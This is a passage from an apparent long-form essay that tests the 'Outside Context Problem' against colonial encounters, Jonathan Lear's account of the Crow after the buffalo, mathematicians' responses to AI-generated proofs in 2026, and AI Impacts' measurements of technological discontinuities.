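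Atahualpa gave his Spanish captors a roomful of gold, believing it would save his life. From captivity he ordered the killing of Huascar, the rival claimant to the throne, whom the Spaniards might have used against him. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa anyway in July 1533. *The Tradition of the Apotheosis in Early Spanish America* (Griffiths, 2024) describes how Huascar's partisans then fought on the Spanish side, together with the Cañaris, the Huancas and the Chachapoyas. The Spaniards entered Cuzco, the capital, that November.

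The Spanish installed Manco Inca, another son of Huayna Capac, as a puppet ruler. In 1536 he rebelled and besieged about 190 of them in Cuzco with an army of perhaps 100,000. The Incas had learned a good deal by then. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, cites examples from Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* of Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The siege failed after most of a year, and Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the mountains towards the Amazon. His successors held out there until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca.

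### Nine people in ten

Far more people died of disease than in battle. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population of the Americas fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600, a loss of 54.5 million people, or 90 per cent. The interquartile range is 39.0 to 72.4 million deaths.

The estimate of 60.5 million people in 1492 combines 119 published estimates for seven regions, with no attempt to judge which were better. The figure for 1600, 6 million, is the median of only a handful of estimates. The published range for the percentage lost, 87 to 92, is narrow because it allows only the starting population to vary. Six million survivors out of 44.8 million is a loss of 87 per cent, and out of 78.2 million it is 92. The cited estimates for the population after the epidemics go as high as 14.4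 million, and with that many survivors the loss from 60.5 million would be 76 per cent. The true range is therefore wider than the published one, though the loss was catastrophic on any plausible figure.

The Black Death killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europeans. Koch and colleagues argue that disease could have killed 90 per cent of people in the Americas because many new diseases struck in succession. If each of eight diseases kills 30 per cent of those still alive, about 6 per cent survive them all (0.7⁸). War, slavery and hunger also killed people, and made the sick less likely to recover.

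The historian David S. Jones objects to the common explanation that Native Americans had "no immunity" to European diseases. They may have lacked certain genes, lacked the antibodies that Europeans acquired as children, or been too hungry and exhausted to resist infection. The colonists caused only the last of these, so the distinction affects how much of the disaster anyone could have prevented.

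Scholars also disagree about how much smallpox helped Cortés. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) discusses an article by Francis Brooks, who thought the epidemic of 1520 was "a mild attack". Koch and colleagues follow McCaa's later estimate that it killed between 30 and 50 per cent of the people of Mexico. Even on that estimate, much of the dying came after the conquest, because the Mexica state fell in about two years while the population collapsed over most of a century. Another epidemic, in 1545 to 1548, may have killed 80 per cent of those who were left, and by then Spaniards had governed Mexico for a generation.

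### The story of the white gods

Historians of Mexico now mostly reject the popular story that the Mexica took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, a god who had promised to return from the east that year. It is the best-known historical account of a people with no concept for what had arrived.

Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. In 1552, his former secretary, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never crossed the Atlantic, printed the claim that the Mexica thought the Spaniards were divine. Townsend draws on work by Susan Gillespie to show that the full story of Quetzalcoatl's return did not exist until the 1560s, when the friar Bernardino de Sahagún edited the Florentine Codex, a long account of Mexica life and history. In the codex, people also take an earlier captain, who landed in 1518, for Quetzalcoatl, which undermines the supposed match between the date of Cortés's arrival and the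 date of the god's expected return.

Sahagún's assistants, who wrote the codex in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, were sons and grandsons of the city's priests and nobles. Their families had been expected to know the future, and people blamed them for failing to see the Spaniards coming. Townsend suggests that the assistants filled their account with comets and other omens for this reason, because they preferred a story in which their grandfathers had known and despaired to one in which they had been taken by surprise. The same motive may have shaped other accounts of societies that foresaw their own ruin.

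The Mexica called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend explains that the Mexica normally named people after their town or their office, and the newcomers had neither. *Teotl* could mean a god, but also a dangerous spirit or a person who played one in a ceremony. Cortés evidently understood these meanings, because when local allies wanted help against the Mexica, he sent them Heredia, a lame old musketeer with one blind eye and a scarred face, to be their *teotl*.

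Griffiths finds much the same elsewhere. Columbus reported that islanders thought his men had come from heaven, but the Spanish word also means "sky". Álvar Núñez Cabeza de Vaca, who lived for years among the peoples north of Mexico, explained that they said anything came from the sky if they did not know its origin. Later editions of his book left this explanation out. Some Spaniards encouraged the error. When Hernando de Soto told Quigaltum, a chief on the Mississippi, that he was the son of the sun, Quigaltum replied that he would believe him if he dried up the great river.

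The story of Moctezuma's surrender has much the same weakness. Kirkus Reviews notes that most of it comes from a letter Cortés wrote to his king. Cortés needed the surrender because the king could legally annex only lands that submitted willingly or that he won in a just war. Restall set out to write a book about that one day, and told Publishers Weekly in *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that many of the facts "turned out to not really be facts".

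The first condition of an Outside Context Problem therefore held much more briefly than in the legend. Some villagers on the coast thought that horse and rider were a single animal, but they realised their mistake within days. During the siege, the Mexica made extra-long spears to reach horsemen and steered their canoes in zigzags to make them harder for the gunners to hit. They captured a cannon, saw that it was useless without powder and skilled gunners, and sank it in the lake to keep the Spaniards from recovering it.

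### Four other encounters

Japan had much more warning. From 1641 its government required the Dutch traders at Nagasaki to report each year on events abroad. Through them and Chinese merchants, it learned that Britain had beaten China in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. In 1852 the Dutch warned that an American squadron was coming and named its commander, Matthew Perry, but the government did little. In July 1853 Perry steamed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships. His arrival is the closest historical parallel to the ship in Banks's story, except that some people on shore had read about steam engines in Dutch books.

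Perry came back the next year and got his treaty. Further treaties let foreigners in Japan answer only to their own courts and limited the tariffs Japan could charge. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Choshu, fought Western warships in the 1860s, lost, bought Western weapons and overthrew the government in 1868. The new rulers abolished the domains, conscripted commoners and ended the privileges of the samurai, the warrior class to which most of them belonged. Japan got rid of the foreign courts in 1899 and defeated Russia in 1905. It stayed independent, but hardly any of the institutions Perry had seen survived unchanged.

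Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy in 1889. The Italian text made his country a protectorate, while the Amharic text merely allowed him to use Italian diplomats. He rejected the Italian reading and meanwhile bought rifles from France, Russia and Italy itself. On 1 March 1896 about 17,000 troops under Italian command attacked roughly 100,000 Ethiopians near Adwa and suffered a disastrous defeat. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year. It invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

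James Cook, the first recorded European visitor to Hawaii, arrived in 1778. Hawaiians killed him the following year, and anthropologists still argue about whether they had taken him for their god Lono. A local chief, Kamehameha, acquired guns and two British sailors who could use them, and by 1810 he ruled all the islands. His successors adopted a constitution, and Britain and France recognised the kingdom in 1843. Meanwhile, disease was killing much of the population. Estimates of the population in 1778 range from little more than 100,000 to 800,000, and by 1890 about 40,000 Hawaiians remained. Planters and businessmen, many of them American, came to own most of the economy. In 1893 a group of them overthrew the queen while American marines stood by, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898. Hawaii survived Cook's arrival and lost its independence 115 years later, which is closer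 to the gradual process Kulveit and colleagues describe than to the sudden conquest on Banks's beach.

Tasmania came closest to the full stop in Banks's description of an Outside Context Problem. Between 3,000 and 7,000 people probably lived there in 1803, when the British founded a colony. Their ancestors had been cut off from the Australian mainland for some ten thousand years. The colonists wanted the grasslands for sheep, and from the mid-1820s the two sides fought the Black War. The Tasmanians soon learned how long a musket took to reload and attacked during that time. In 1830 some 2,200 men formed a line across the settled districts to drive the Tasmanians out, but caught only two people. By then, though, there were about 24,000 colonists. The government moved around 200 surviving Tasmanians to Flinders Island, where most of them died, and in 1847 it brought 47 back to the main island.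 Many thousands of Tasmanians today descend from the island's first people, mostly through women who had lived with seal hunters on the smaller islands.

### What made the difference

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a historian of any one of these countries could quarrel with its row.

| Society | Foreknowledge | Gap in arms | New disease | Internal division | Time to adapt | Outcome |
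|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica | Ships sighted from 1517 | Very large | Severe | Severe; subjects and neighbours joined the Spaniards | About two years | State destroyed |
| Incas | Some reports | Very large | Severe, cause disputed | Civil war | About four years from first contact | State destroyed; a remnant lasted until 1572 |
| Tasmanians | Occasional visiting ships | Large | Severe, mostly later | Several separate peoples | About twenty years before open war | Near-destruction |
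| Hawaiians | None before 1778 | Large, then smaller | Severe | Rival chiefs, then unity | About a century | Independence lost in 1893 |
| Japanese | Two centuries of Dutch reports | Large, then small | Slight by comparison | Short civil war | Decades | Independent, but remade |
| Ethiopians | Long contact with Europe | Small by 1896 | Cattle plague and famine | Rivals united against Italy | Decades | Independent until 1936 |

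Foreknowledge helped most when it included news of what had happened to another society. Japan learned from China's defeat in the Opium War without suffering the same defeat itself. Atahualpa, by contrast, seems to have known nothing of Moctezuma, although Tenochtitlan had fallen only eleven years earlier. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done there, and Townsend counts printing presses among the Spaniards' military advantages because they spread this kind of news. In 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica goldwork at an exhibition in Brussels.

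Historians disagree about how much arms mattered. Townsend thinks technology made a European victory certain in the end, whether under Cortés or someone after him. The newer histories that Dyck reviews emphasise local alliances, and Restall argues, in the words of the Publishers Weekly review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, that the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives". The two views can be reconciled. Without their allies the Spaniards would have starved or drowned, but the allies stayed partly because of what the Spaniards could do on horseback and how many ships might follow. The alliances explain why Tenochtitlan fell in 1521, but Spain could have kept trying if that attempt had failed, because it had the ships to send more men.

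A gap in arms matters less if the weaker side can buy weapons. Menelik could buy rifles because European powers competed with one another and their merchants wanted money, whereas nobody would sell horses to the Mexica. But a country that imports its rifles may still have no defence against aircraft forty years later.

Disease did the most damage in places that had long been separate from Eurasia and Africa. Besides reducing the population, it destabilised politics by killing rulers and leaving their heirs to fight. Japan had encountered smallpox long before Perry came. Koch and colleagues list an epidemic there in 735 that killed about 30 per cent of the population, so by the time he arrived, most Japanese adults had probably survived the disease in childhood.

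Internal division gave the newcomers allies, but an empire that obeyed one man was vulnerable to his capture. The Maya had no single ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. In Japan, division may even have helped, because the domains of Satsuma and Choshu could replace a government that was too slow to change.

A society needed time to use its other advantages. Japan took fifteen years after Perry's visit just to change its government, and several more decades to build a modern army and navy. It had that time partly because Britain was busy in China and India, and the United States was soon fighting a civil war. Hawaii had more time than anyone and used it well, but its population shrank faster than it could build institutions.

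The table leaves out what the newcomers wanted, which may have mattered as much as anything in it. Perry wanted ports and trade. The Spaniards wanted tribute and labour, so they had some reason to keep their subjects alive, however badly they treated them. The colonists in Tasmania wanted land and had convicts to work it, so they had no use for the people who lived there. Banks's Emperor is among the less dangerous newcomers because he wants tax.

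### Nobody has counted

No historian or social scientist appears to have systematically counted the societies that met a much stronger one and recorded how many survived. Lists of former colonies leave out most of the peoples who disappeared, because the lists start from modern countries and most of those peoples never had one. The six cases were chosen largely because their outcomes are famous, so they cannot show what share of societies survived. They show that such an encounter can destroy a society but does not always do so, which is not enough to support Banks's word "most".

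A count would also have to define an encounter. Griffiths describes a string of Spanish expeditions that ended badly. Alonso de Ojeda founded a settlement on the coast of South America in 1502, but a mutiny and local resistance drove him out within three months. Juan Ponce de León was attacked with arrows in Florida in 1513, went back in 1521 and died of a wound. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón's expedition lost most of its men, and Soto died by the Mississippi having gained nothing from his travels. If each expedition counts as a separate encounter, the weaker side won quite often, but nearly all of the peoples who won had lost three centuries later.

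The problem is worse because the winners produced most of the written record. Townsend notes that Cortés's letters are the only surviving documents about the conquest of Mexico that a participant certainly wrote at the time, and that no Mexica account survives from the 1520s or 1530s. The record for Peru is even thinner. Columbus's journal of his first voyage survives only in a version by Bartolomé de las Casas, who paraphrased about four fifths of it. Peoples whom nobody conquered, or whom disease destroyed before any European met them, may have left no written trace.

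### Whether bewilderment did any harm

Mexico and Peru suggest that surprise made the Spaniards' first blow easier but did not decide the war. Each society had a second round against the Spaniards, after it had come to know them, and still lost. By the summer of 1520 the Mexica had lived alongside the Spaniards for more than seven months and knew what horses, guns and steel could do. They drove the Spaniards out, which suggests that the knowledge helped, but a year later they had been defeated. Manco Inca had been the Spaniards' puppet ruler and knew them better still, and he also failed. These are crude tests, because by the second round the Spaniards had more men and more allies, and an epidemic had struck.

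Disease is the best candidate for a case where lacking a concept was enough to kill people. Koch and colleagues mention that Native Americans had no experience of quarantine, and people who fled or visited the sick probably carried infection from town to town. Mediterranean ports had isolated ships from infected places since the fourteenth century. Yet the Spaniards did not know what caused smallpox either, and could not have stopped it even if they had wanted to. Their advantages were the practice of quarantine and immunity from childhood infections.

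Ordinary ignorance did more visible damage, as when Atahualpa walked into Pizarro's trap. Moctezuma knew how many Spaniards had landed but could not learn how many more there were in Spain. According to a chronicle based on Mexica informants, he had priests and sages search their books for any mention of the strangers, and they found none. Only one man told him anything useful, warning that these were scouts and others would follow. The chronicler wrote decades later, so the warning may be hindsight. If the man existed, he told Moctezuma what he most needed to know without being able to explain a compass or a printing press.

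## How a way of life can end while its people survive

Japan stayed independent after Perry's visit, but the samurai lost their way of life. The fourth condition for an Outside Context Problem, that the event ends or remakes the society, describes their case only loosely, because "remakes" could mean anything from a new tax to the loss of everything a person had lived for. Jonathan Lear, an American philosopher and psychoanalyst, examined that kind of loss in *Radical Hope* (2006), a book about the Crow people of Montana.

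The Crow lived by hunting buffalo on the northern plains, and fought the Sioux and other neighbours for the land where the herds grazed. By the mid-1880s white hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo, the United States had largely ended war between the tribes, and the Crow were living on a reservation. In old age their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman and described many hunts and raids. He said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts "fell to the ground", and "After this nothing happened." He would not continue his story past that point, although he lived until 1932.

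Most readers would take this for grief. Lear asks instead what the sentence might mean if it were literally true.

### Counting coup

His answer starts from the act that gave the chief his name. To count coup was to prove one's courage against an enemy, and some ways of doing it earned more honour than others. The first act on Linderman's list, quoted in Public Discourse (2023), is striking an armed, fighting enemy with a coup-stick, whip or bow before otherwise hurting him. Striking the first enemy to fall also counted, whoever had killed him, and so did stealing a horse tied to a lodge in the enemy's camp. A warrior who planted his stick in the ground during a battle had to hold that spot or die.

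Lear explains why nomadic hunters might prize such acts above killing. Crow territory moved with the herds, so the tribe held it only as long as its rivals accepted a boundary they could not cross. A coup forced an enemy to recognise that boundary. It therefore required both a brave man with a stick and an enemy who contested the land and understood what the stick meant.

On the reservation, the Crow had no enemy to count coup against. Lear uses a story about a restaurant to separate two kinds of impossibility. A customer orders a buffalo burger, and the waiter tells her that the last buffalo is gone. She can't have the burger, but she did order it. If people gave up restaurants altogether, she could stand in the same building and say the same words without ordering anything, because the act of ordering would no longer exist. Counting coup became impossible in this second way. A Crow who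 planted his stick in a field in 1890 could not even have failed, since failing would have required an enemy to drive him off.

The loss reached far beyond the warriors. In a 2007 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor repeats Lear's quotation from an anthropologist who had visited the Crow about a century earlier. The anthropologist reported that girls as well as boys were named after a famous man's exploit, and that the Sun Dance, a major religious ceremony, was a prayer for revenge. A father on the reservation could still love his son, but much of what he knew how to teach him was for a life the boy would never lead. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." On Lear's reading, many things happened after the buffalo went, but none could count as an event in the only kind of story the Crow knew how to tell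 about themselves.

Unlike Banks's islanders, the Crow by then knew the white men well and had fought beside them. But they had no idea what living well as a Crow would mean once their way of life had ended, and they could not have learned it from any amount of information about the white men.

### The chickadee

Plenty Coups behaved as if things could still happen to him. Museum of Dreams' *The Chickadee Dream* tells how, at nine, he spent several days alone in the woods as part of a ritual of manhood and dreamed of a storm that knocked down every tree but one. A chickadee sat in the remaining tree. The Crow admired this small bird for its ability to listen and change course. They came to understand the dream as a warning that their way of life would end and a promise that they might survive if they watched and learned as the bird did.

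The Crow learned from the dream how to look for a new way of living, but not what it would be. Lear calls the attitude the dream made possible radical hope, hope for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". A farmer who hopes for rain knows what rain is, but the Crow could hope only that something good would come, that they would learn to recognise it, and that it would still be theirs in some sense.

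Lear also needs a kind of courage that can exist without battles. He keeps Aristotle's idea that courage lies between cowardice and rashness, but drops its connection to the battlefield. The result is a "thin" concept, one with little detail specific to any one culture. Courage in this sense means facing a frightening situation as it really is and acting without fully understanding what one is aiming at.

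Plenty Coups's policy was pragmatic. He joined the United States in its wars against rival tribes, and explained that the Crow did this to save their country, not because they loved the white man. He urged young people to go to university so that whites could no longer use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. In the early twentieth century he led delegations to Washington to argue that the tribe should keep its land.

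Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader whose people defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in 1876, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear says that both he and Plenty Coups deserve respect, and declines to choose between them. He is more critical of Sitting Bull's part in the Ghost Dance, a religious movement of around 1890 whose followers expected the dead and the buffalo to return. Its followers knew exactly what they wanted, which was the old world back. Taylor thinks that Lear favours Plenty Coups in spite of himself, because Lear's account presents Plenty Coups as more rooted in reality.

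The results do not show clearly whether the Crow fared better by cooperating with the United States than the Sioux did by fighting it. An 1851 treaty recognised about 38 million acres as Crow land, and the reservation now covers about 2.3 million. The Sioux also have several large reservations. Police killed the Sioux leader Sitting Bull in 1890 while trying to arrest him, whereas the Crow chief Plenty Coups lived into his eighties, so cooperation was at least safer for the chief.

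### Objections to Lear

Taylor is unsure that anyone can sustain radical hope without faith in something, such as God, history or human resilience. The Crow believed that God protected them, so Plenty Coups's life cannot show that radical hope can survive without faith.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raises a more basic objection in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009). He argues that Lear wavers between a way of life that has become impossible and one that has become unintelligible. In both restaurant stories the customer can still miss her burger. For the practice to become unintelligible, she would have to become a vegetarian who can't conceive of anyone wanting one. Dreyfus compares the two cases to losing the person you love and falling out of love. He asks whether Plenty Coups, when he left his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier in 1921, was giving up a life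 he could no longer lead or one whose point he could no longer see.

Lear replied in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that the threat is to practical intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if one frames the problem in terms of theoretical reason. The distinction fits Plenty Coups. He could explain to Linderman what a coup was and why men risked their lives for one, so it still made sense to him in theory, but he could not use it to decide what to do the next morning. This seems a good answer, though it means that a people can go through such a collapse while fully understanding what they have lost.

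The evidence for Lear's reading is thin. As Toole points out in an essay on how Lear handles the evidence, Plenty Coups spoke through a translator. According to Museum of Dreams, he told Linderman straight after the famous remark that "you know that part of my life as well as I do". Perhaps he saw no need to describe years that his listener had also lived through. Lear admits in Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective* that he does not know what Plenty Coups meant, and was asking what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. Webb (2025), who applies the idea to universities in *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*, observes that Lear cares less about what happened to the Crow than about the general question. Lear therefore makes a good case that a way of life can end like this, but a weaker case that the Crow way of life did.

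Lear asks how one should face the possibility that one's culture might collapse, but some Native scholars describe peoples whose cultures already have. Ivakhiv (2022), in *Sharpening our moral clarity*, reports the Dakota scholar Kim TallBear's view that the climate crisis continues what Indigenous peoples and enslaved Africans have suffered for centuries. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte makes a similar point in For The Wild's *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*, where he says that his ancestors would have seen today's landscape as a dystopia. Neither scholar is replying to Lear in these sources.

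TallBear's account also includes the cause of the buffalo's disappearance. Hunters shot the animals for their hides, and many army officers were glad to see the tribes lose their food supply. Lear foresees the complaint that Plenty Coups's hope did not face up to the evil done to his people. He answers that this hope was still a remarkable achievement, partly because it avoided despair.

When Lear spoke at the tribal college on the Crow reservation, the elders wanted practical advice. One asked who his people were, and when he said he was Jewish, they asked how the Jews had survived. He kept going back, and years later he watched the Crow curator Nina Sanders struggle for a year over an exhibition of Crow art and history at the Field Museum in Chicago. At the celebration a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today."

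Lear agreed that she had. This is a problem for the strict form of his argument, that nothing can count as counting coup once the tribes have stopped fighting. The obvious fix is to say that nothing could count by the standards of 1890. The Crow later extended the concept in a way that Lear thinks Plenty Coups could never have imagined. If so, people living through such a change may be unable to tell whether a practice has ended or is becoming something else.

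### Ships full of ancestors

People can also stretch their existing concepts to cover something new. From 1919, prophets on the Gulf of Papua announced that a steamer was coming with the people's dead ancestors and a cargo of goods. Their followers put up flagpoles and laid tables in the European style to receive it. Colonial officials called this the Vailala Madness, and later writers classed it with other Melanesian movements as a "cargo cult".

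Peter Worsley, a British sociologist, surveyed the cargo cults of Melanesia in *The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957) and found them more reasonable than colonial officials had. Islanders saw Europeans receive a steady supply of goods by ship, apparently without making any themselves. In the islanders' experience, ritual and the goodwill of ancestors helped produce wealth, so they reasonably supposed that the Europeans had a ritual secret. Worsley also saw the movements as an early form of nationalism, because they united villages that had never had a common government.

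The American anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom attacked the label in *Cargo Cult* (1993). He traced it to a 1945 article in *Pacific Islands Monthly*, a magazine for the region's white residents, and argued that it lumps together very different movements. He thought its popularity showed more about Western ideas of desire than about Melanesia. Some of the confusion attributed to the islanders came from outsiders' accounts, as with the story that the Mexica took Cortés for a god.

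With both the prophets' steamer and the chickadee, people used an old kind of authority to interpret a situation that their ancestors had never faced. The main difference is that the chickadee told the Crow to find out how the newcomers did things.

### Mathematicians after the AI proofs

A much milder case is under way in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where machines have begun to do what many researchers spent their careers hoping to do themselves. The researchers who have written about it do not mention the Crow, and the comparison is this report's own.

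On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. One was a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". Almost no human appeared to have understood any of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz found the paper on her own problem so badly written that she could not read it without AI help, and she called its central construction "alien craziness". She still thought there might be a more natural proof. She also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

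Others had similarly mixed feelings. In August, *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) described seeing OpenAI reach a problem Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a student. By November, two companies had proved the same famous conjecture on the same day, and Aaronson titled his post about it *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, complaining that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, but he calls the association's position untenable. He argues that mathematical problems are open to anyone, and that the objectors gave no reason why holding back would serve the public as well as their own careers. He adds that nobody could enforce such restraint once anyone with a subscription can do the same work.

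The committee of STOC, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, chose to change its rules. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee writes that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding them, or knowing why anyone cares. Such authors could not answer basic questions after a talk. The committee, which has 99 members, debated the matter and voted for five experiments:

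- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- Authors are no longer anonymous.
- The organisers post every submission publicly.
- An author must explain the paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may all use AI, but must disclose it.

Submissions rose despite the limit. The previous two conferences drew about 800 each, the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC lists 1,665.

The video is the most revealing change because it makes an author's understanding almost a condition of entry. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits, although the committee insists that it still mainly evaluates the paper. A correct proof of an important theorem can therefore be rejected because its author cannot explain it.

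Hiring committees face the same difficulty. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, asks how anyone can tell what an author contributed to a paper that AI helped to write. Authors disclose their use of AI, but they will word the disclosures carefully once jobs depend on them. Recommendation letters used to help, but AI now seems to write many of those too. Fortnow recommends guidelines from a group of theory faculty. Under these, committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, perhaps at a blackboard. He wonders why it took AI to make his field put quality ahead of quantity.

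Some institutions did so earlier. Huiberts notes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that European hiring committees often ask for three papers and German and Dutch funding agencies also judge researchers on a few publications.

### A lost standard or a revised one

Being the first to solve a famous open problem is more like counting coup than simply proving a theorem is. Proving a theorem needs no opponent, and a mathematician can still do it after a machine has. Solving an open problem first was an exploit, which impressed people because able colleagues had tried and failed. If anyone can get an answer to any clearly stated question by paying a subscription, a mathematician could do all the same work without performing that exploit. *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (Harlev, 2026) reports that some mathematicians already expect AI to solve every problem before a human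 can.

The exploit also served as a test, as a doctoral thesis does. Lemire (2026), in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine*, estimates that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good thesis in a few weeks. If he is right, universities can no longer use a thesis to judge its author's ability, however good the mathematics is.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton theorist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should respond by deciding again what they value. Hard theorems used to settle most questions about what was important by themselves, he says, so mathematicians could avoid discussing taste and purpose. He thinks they now have to say whether they are after understanding, sport, joy or applications. He accepts that this means moving the goalposts, and calls it part of the job. He compares it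 to the invention of alchemy, after which nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating because the price of gold had collapsed within hours.

A few weeks before the October release, Aaronson had complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) about people who keep moving the goalposts. He and Braverman do not really disagree, because Aaronson means people who deny that AI can do something, see it done, and then pretend they never denied it, while Braverman means people who admit what AI can do and change what they admire. In practice the two groups may be hard to tell apart, since someone whose skill has just lost its value has a strong motive to conclude that something else mattered all along.

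The evidence so far favours revision. Mathematicians valued understanding long before AI, and committees are now giving more weight to two old methods, blackboard talks and short lists of papers. Taylor thought that a culture recovers by drawing new meaning from its own traditions, and this looks like a modest example. Unlike the Crow, who had little say in their new rules, the theorists voted on theirs. But understanding could become a weak test as well. AI can coach an author for a video, and learning to explain a machine's proof perfectly shows something different from finding a proof.

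Braverman insists that a machine cannot decide what matters to people. That is probably true, but a practice also needs enough people who care about the same things. He says that the community can set its own standards credibly only while many people are still doing the work. Counting coup depended on an enemy who understood what the coup stick meant. Mathematical understanding likewise earns respect only among people who have enough of it to recognise it in others, so it could lose its meaning as a standard if too few students take up the subject.

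Even then, mathematicians would lose less than the Crow did. Taylor imagines a virtuoso violinist whose world of concerts suddenly disappears. This is a hard blow, but she may still have a marriage, a church or another way to earn a living, and her success in those never depended much on the violin. The Crow had no separate parts of life to fall back on. A tenured professor is in roughly the violinist's position, and still has a salary. Doctoral students are worse off, because they trained for one standard and will apply for jobs under another. Harlev, also a doctoral student, wants hiring committees to write the new standard into this year's job advertisements.

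## Whether technology arrives in jumps, and whether anyone saw machine intelligence coming

Mathematicians had known for years that machines were getting better at proofs, but the change still overtook many of them within a few months. Researchers can measure only two of the four conditions for an Outside Context Problem, suddenness and surprise. They can measure suddenness by how far a technology jumped above its past trend, and surprise by comparing forecasts with what happened.

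### How to measure a jump

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020), the research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which are jumps in performance far above an earlier trend. The investigation covers 38 trends, including building height, lamp brightness and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

The researchers chose these trends by looking for jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some by offering a reward, and pursued those for which they could find figures. Because the sample wasn't random, their totals give only a loose upper limit on how common jumps are.

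They measured each jump by how many years early it came. For a trend that rises by r units a year, the size of a jump is

J = (new − old)/r − t,

where t is the number of years since the old record. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of normal progress and took five, so J is 95 years. If a trend grows by a steady percentage, the same method works with doublings in place of units.

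The researchers called a jump of at least a hundred years "large". One researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real break, since a point can easily miss a line through scattered data. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones, caused by ten events, passed this test.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years early |
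|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
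| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these numbers depend heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ships had been growing by a steady percentage. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that allows for this shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years.

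Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, clear jump. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked less closely at a wider set of 50 technologies and found big jumps in 12. He guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, and thought even this might be too high. Nobody seems to have made a larger count since.

### Seven thousand years in one bomb

The largest jump in the table is also the one people most often compare to AI. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the work of one kilogram of it. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace (2020) writes that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, which is one doubling every 500 years. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 rated about 4,500. That is 2,250 times the earlier figure, or a little over 11 more doublings, which would have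 taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gets about 7,000 years.

The same page shows no jump in cost comparable to the jump of several thousand years in explosive power for a given weight. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace. Including the factories and research, the figure is $111,000. (This slightly overstates the bomb's relative cost, because its price includes the casing and the TNT's doesn't.) Paul Christiano's *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, when the stockpile had passed 100, atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper than firebombing a city.

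This suggests that whether a technology jumped depends on the measure used. AI Impacts thinks progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for small improvements there.

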